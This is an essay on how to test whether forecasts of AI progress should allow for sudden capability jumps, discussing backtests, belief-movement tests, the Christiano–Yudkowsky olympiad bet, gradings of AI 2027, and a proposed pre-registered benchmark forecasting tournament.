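A backtest lets a researcher test her method without waiting for new outcomes. She picks a past date, makes the forecast her method would have produced from the data available then, scores it against what happened, and moves on to the next date. If she makes a one-year forecast every quarter, neighbouring forecasts cover overlapping periods, so three years of data contain only about three separate tests.

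Epoch AI tried one such date, September 2024. A straight line fitted to its capability scores up to then slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model. Epoch AI chose the date because it was the worst moment for a trend forecast. That is reasonable for illustrating what can go wrong, but using the date to test allowances for jumps would repeat the forecaster's dilemma. A proper backtest would also include all the dates after which nothing unusual happened.

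Hindsight is harder to remove. Someone who designs an allowance today knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and roughly how much they added. If the designer chooses a 10% chance of a 15-point jump because it fits that history, testing it on the same history proves very little. Basing the allowance on other technologies, such as those AI Impacts studied, and then testing it on AI could reduce the problem. But the designer would still know in hindsight which technologies resemble AI.

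The data also change, because Epoch AI recalculates old models' scores as new results arrive and sometimes corrects the benchmarks. Economists face the same difficulty because governments revise growth figures. Lerch and colleagues therefore made their forecasts from the figures available in each quarter and scored them against the government's second estimate. A backtest of AI forecasts likewise needs a copy of each benchmark table as it stood on each forecast date.

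Language models are poor subjects for backtests because their training data may include the answer. A model trained in 2026 has text about o1 in its training data, and telling it to imagine that it is 2023 doesn't remove that information. If it can search the web, it may also find old pages that someone has since updated. The safest questions are about events after its training data ended. For GPT-5.4, whose data ended in August 2025, that leaves little more than a year of events. A researcher could test older models on older periods, but nobody would use those models to forecast today.

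Researchers can test a method on simulated data because they know whether progress really accelerated. Epoch AI created artificial benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and with a moderate amount of noise its method detected the change within two or three months. But when progress hadn't changed at all, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the 38% rate, if one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method detects all of them, only 23% of the accelerations it reports are real. In the actual data, the 2024 speed-up fell just short of Epoch AI's threshold of a factor of 2.

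### Recording both forecasts in advance

To test an allowance for sudden jumps, a forecaster has to publish two forecasts at the same time, one with the allowance and one without. Publishing both before the outcome is known keeps hindsight from affecting them. Comparing different forecasters isn't enough, because those who expect jumps may also differ from the others in skill, effort or information.

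Grouping people by their long-range views has the same weakness. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks have little to do with human-level AI.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how its own staff, who tend to expect fast progress, did in the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 participants, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat most people on Cybench, the cybersecurity test where the median forecast was far too low. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two on RE-Bench. All three had predicted too much progress on those.

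These are good results, but the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, and nobody recorded what they would have forecast without allowing for jumps. The project's new survey for 2026 closed to entries in January. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on research speed, and run until the end of the year.

Advance predictions are much more useful if some of them can be checked early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise one with intermediate predictions. The article puts the chance of powerful AI, as it defines the term, by early 2027 at about 6%. Without intermediate predictions, people can't learn anything from such a disagreement until the deadline.

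### Checking how beliefs move

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that can begin before the outcome is known. It works because a rational forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she expected to raise her forecast from 10% to 20% next month, she should already be forecasting 20%.

Let $p_t$ be her probability at time *t*. If her expected future probability always equals her present one, then on average

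$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \quad\text{equals}\quad p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T).$$

The left side measures how much her beliefs moved, and the right side measures how much her uncertainty fell, since *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and zero when she is sure. For a question that starts at 10%, the total expected movement by the time the answer is known is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Now suppose she raises her probability from 10% to 30% after every impressive model release and returns to 10% a few weeks later. Each round trip adds 0.08 of movement without making her any more certain. Two round trips add more movement than she should expect over the whole life of the question. If this happens across many questions, she is overreacting to news. If her beliefs instead move less than her uncertainty falls, she is underreacting.

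A single question isn't enough to show either. A public prediction market on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad stood at 58% soon after it opened, and then a single trader pushed it down to 40%. It reached 93% in July 2025 and later resolved to yes. Across those four points, the movement was 0.32, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.24. A rational market could easily have produced such a modest excess.

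The AI Futures Project's forecasts would be a good test case. Its forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier in the first months of 2026. A November update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (AI Futures Project, 2026). Such reversals may be sensible responses to evidence. To check, a researcher would need each forecaster's probability for one fixed event, such as automated coding by the end of 2028, at every update.

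A forecaster who says 10% every month will pass the test until the outcome arrives, whether the right probability is 1% or 40%. The test is therefore more useful for checking how forecasters revise an allowance than for checking its size. It is also limited by the shortage of independent cases, because one model release can change a forecaster's answers to dozens of questions.

### The olympiad prediction

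The best-known prediction of this kind is a small one about whether an AI would win gold at one of the mathematical olympiads from 2022 to 2025. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it in November 2021, Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and set out in advance how much each result should count.

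Gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so a gold medal doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08}=2.$$

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about a two-thirds chance of being the better one. Without a gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

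Even that shift may be too large. One commenter argued for about 1.05 to one, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed that it was reasonable for readers not to update much. He had also warned that the result would be weak evidence about trend extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate and companies had invested little in proving theorems. Still, he had expected a gold medal to raise his own probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

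If events like this really happen 16% of the time, each such question moves the odds towards Yudkowsky by an average of 0.05 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Odds of 20 to one are 4.3 bits, so reaching them would take about 87 independent questions.

According to the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, people also disagreed about whether the wording required the AI to exist before the 2025 olympiad or only by the end of that year. Both men had used the end-of-year date early in their conversation. The official challenge they were discussing required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, which Yudkowsky thought had little to do with whether the capability existed.

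### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* made many more predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared 15 numerical predictions with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. But it judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first so that computing power, which accounted for 7 of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

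Some of the individual grades depend on equally debatable choices. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace if the prediction comes from a central run of the scenario's model, but at only 66% if it comes from the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The prediction furthest from a clear success was for SWE-bench Verified, where the score was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

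In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders attributes the low grade for AI's effect on research speed mostly to a lower estimate of the starting level, not to slow growth since. By then revenue was further ahead of the scenario, and the companies' valuations had roughly caught up with it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

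It is hard to judge from these grades whether allowing for jumps improves forecasts. *AI 2027* describes one sequence of events and doesn't give probabilities to the alternatives, so nobody can calculate its log score. Progress could also run at 65% of a very fast scenario's pace and still be well above the earlier trend. Most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027, when AI takes over the research, so the 2025 grades barely test the part that a trend forecaster would dispute.

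The graders used the result to adjust their forecast. If the scenario runs at 65% of its original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence happens between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of in 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that one pace applies to the whole scenario, but a slow start doesn't show that a later feedback loop will be weak.

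Other people have graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly published models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to reinterpret the verdicts later. But the predictions are broad and closely related, and without probabilities they can't show whether Aschenbrenner allowed sensibly for jumps.

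### A test that could start now

A better test would begin with a public list of benchmarks that covers many skills. Each quarter, the organisers would draw ten at random, so nobody could pick those that seemed about to jump. To qualify, a benchmark would need at least a year of results and a best score between 10% and 70%, which leaves room for a jump. For each one, forecasters would give a probability distribution for the best score at the end of the quarter. They would also give the probability of a jump, defined as a score that the trend wouldn't reach until six months later. A published program would calculate the trend the same way every time.

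Benchmarks with scores near zero need a separate group because they have no trend to measure a jump against. Forecasters would still give full distributions for them, and the organisers would report those results separately.

Each forecaster would submit two forecasts on the same day, one with an allowance for jumps and one without, and explain any difference. AI forecasters could take part if their developers froze the version beforehand. The organisers should also enter a simple program that adds the same 10% chance of a jump to every trend forecast. If that program beats the trend forecasts, jumps are common enough to justify always allowing for them. Human or AI forecasters would have to beat the program to show that they can tell when a jump is likely.

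One independent organisation should run all the tests, using the same surrounding software, tools, computing budget and number of attempts for every model. Results that companies report themselves wouldn't count. Costa recommends that any forecast state these conditions, along with the exact version of the benchmark and how its scores relate to those of earlier versions. He also asks forecasters to settle their scoring rules before they run a backtest.

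When a benchmark's maintainers revise it, the organisers should keep running the old version until the open forecasting questions close. If they can't, they could test the same models on both versions and use the results to convert new scores into old ones. Costa calculated that with the seven models METR had measured on both of its task sets, he could reliably detect a distortion in the relation between the two sets only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models. If the organisers have fewer than about 31 models, they should cancel the question for everyone, under a rule that they publish before the first forecast.

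The main result would be the log score on the jump questions. The organisers would also publish the Brier score and a tail-weighted score for the full distributions. Treating every probability below 1% as 1% would prevent one careless zero from deciding the test. It would also reduce the penalty for overconfident trend forecasters, so the organisers should publish the scores without this 1% minimum too.

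Because a jump can hit many benchmarks at once, the organisers would average the adjusted forecasts' advantage across the ten benchmarks and count each quarter as one observation. They would add up these averages, convert the total into odds, and stop when the odds in favour of the adjusted forecasts reach 20 to one. If the unadjusted forecasts are calibrated, the chance of ever reaching those odds is at most one in 20, however often the organisers check. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, and it holds even if all ten benchmarks jump together.

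The rule can stop much sooner than the 1,800-question test because it only requires enough evidence to discredit the unadjusted forecasts. The organisers should therefore not present early stopping as proof that 10% is the right allowance, or even that forecasts with that allowance would keep outperforming the unadjusted ones.

Tests of such adjustments also need a time limit, and five years, or 20 quarters, is about the longest a funder might support. Suppose that the unadjusted forecasts give a 1% chance of a jump each quarter, the adjusted ones give 10%, and jumps affect every benchmark at once. The odds in favor of the adjusted forecasts would then reach 20 to one if two jumps came within the first 18 quarters.

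| True chance of a jump each quarter | Chance of reaching 20 to one within five years |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% |
| 5% | about 23% |
| 10% | about 55% |

If no jump came in five years, the odds against the adjusted forecasts would be only about 7 to 1. The organisers should commit in advance to publishing the final odds even if neither side has won.
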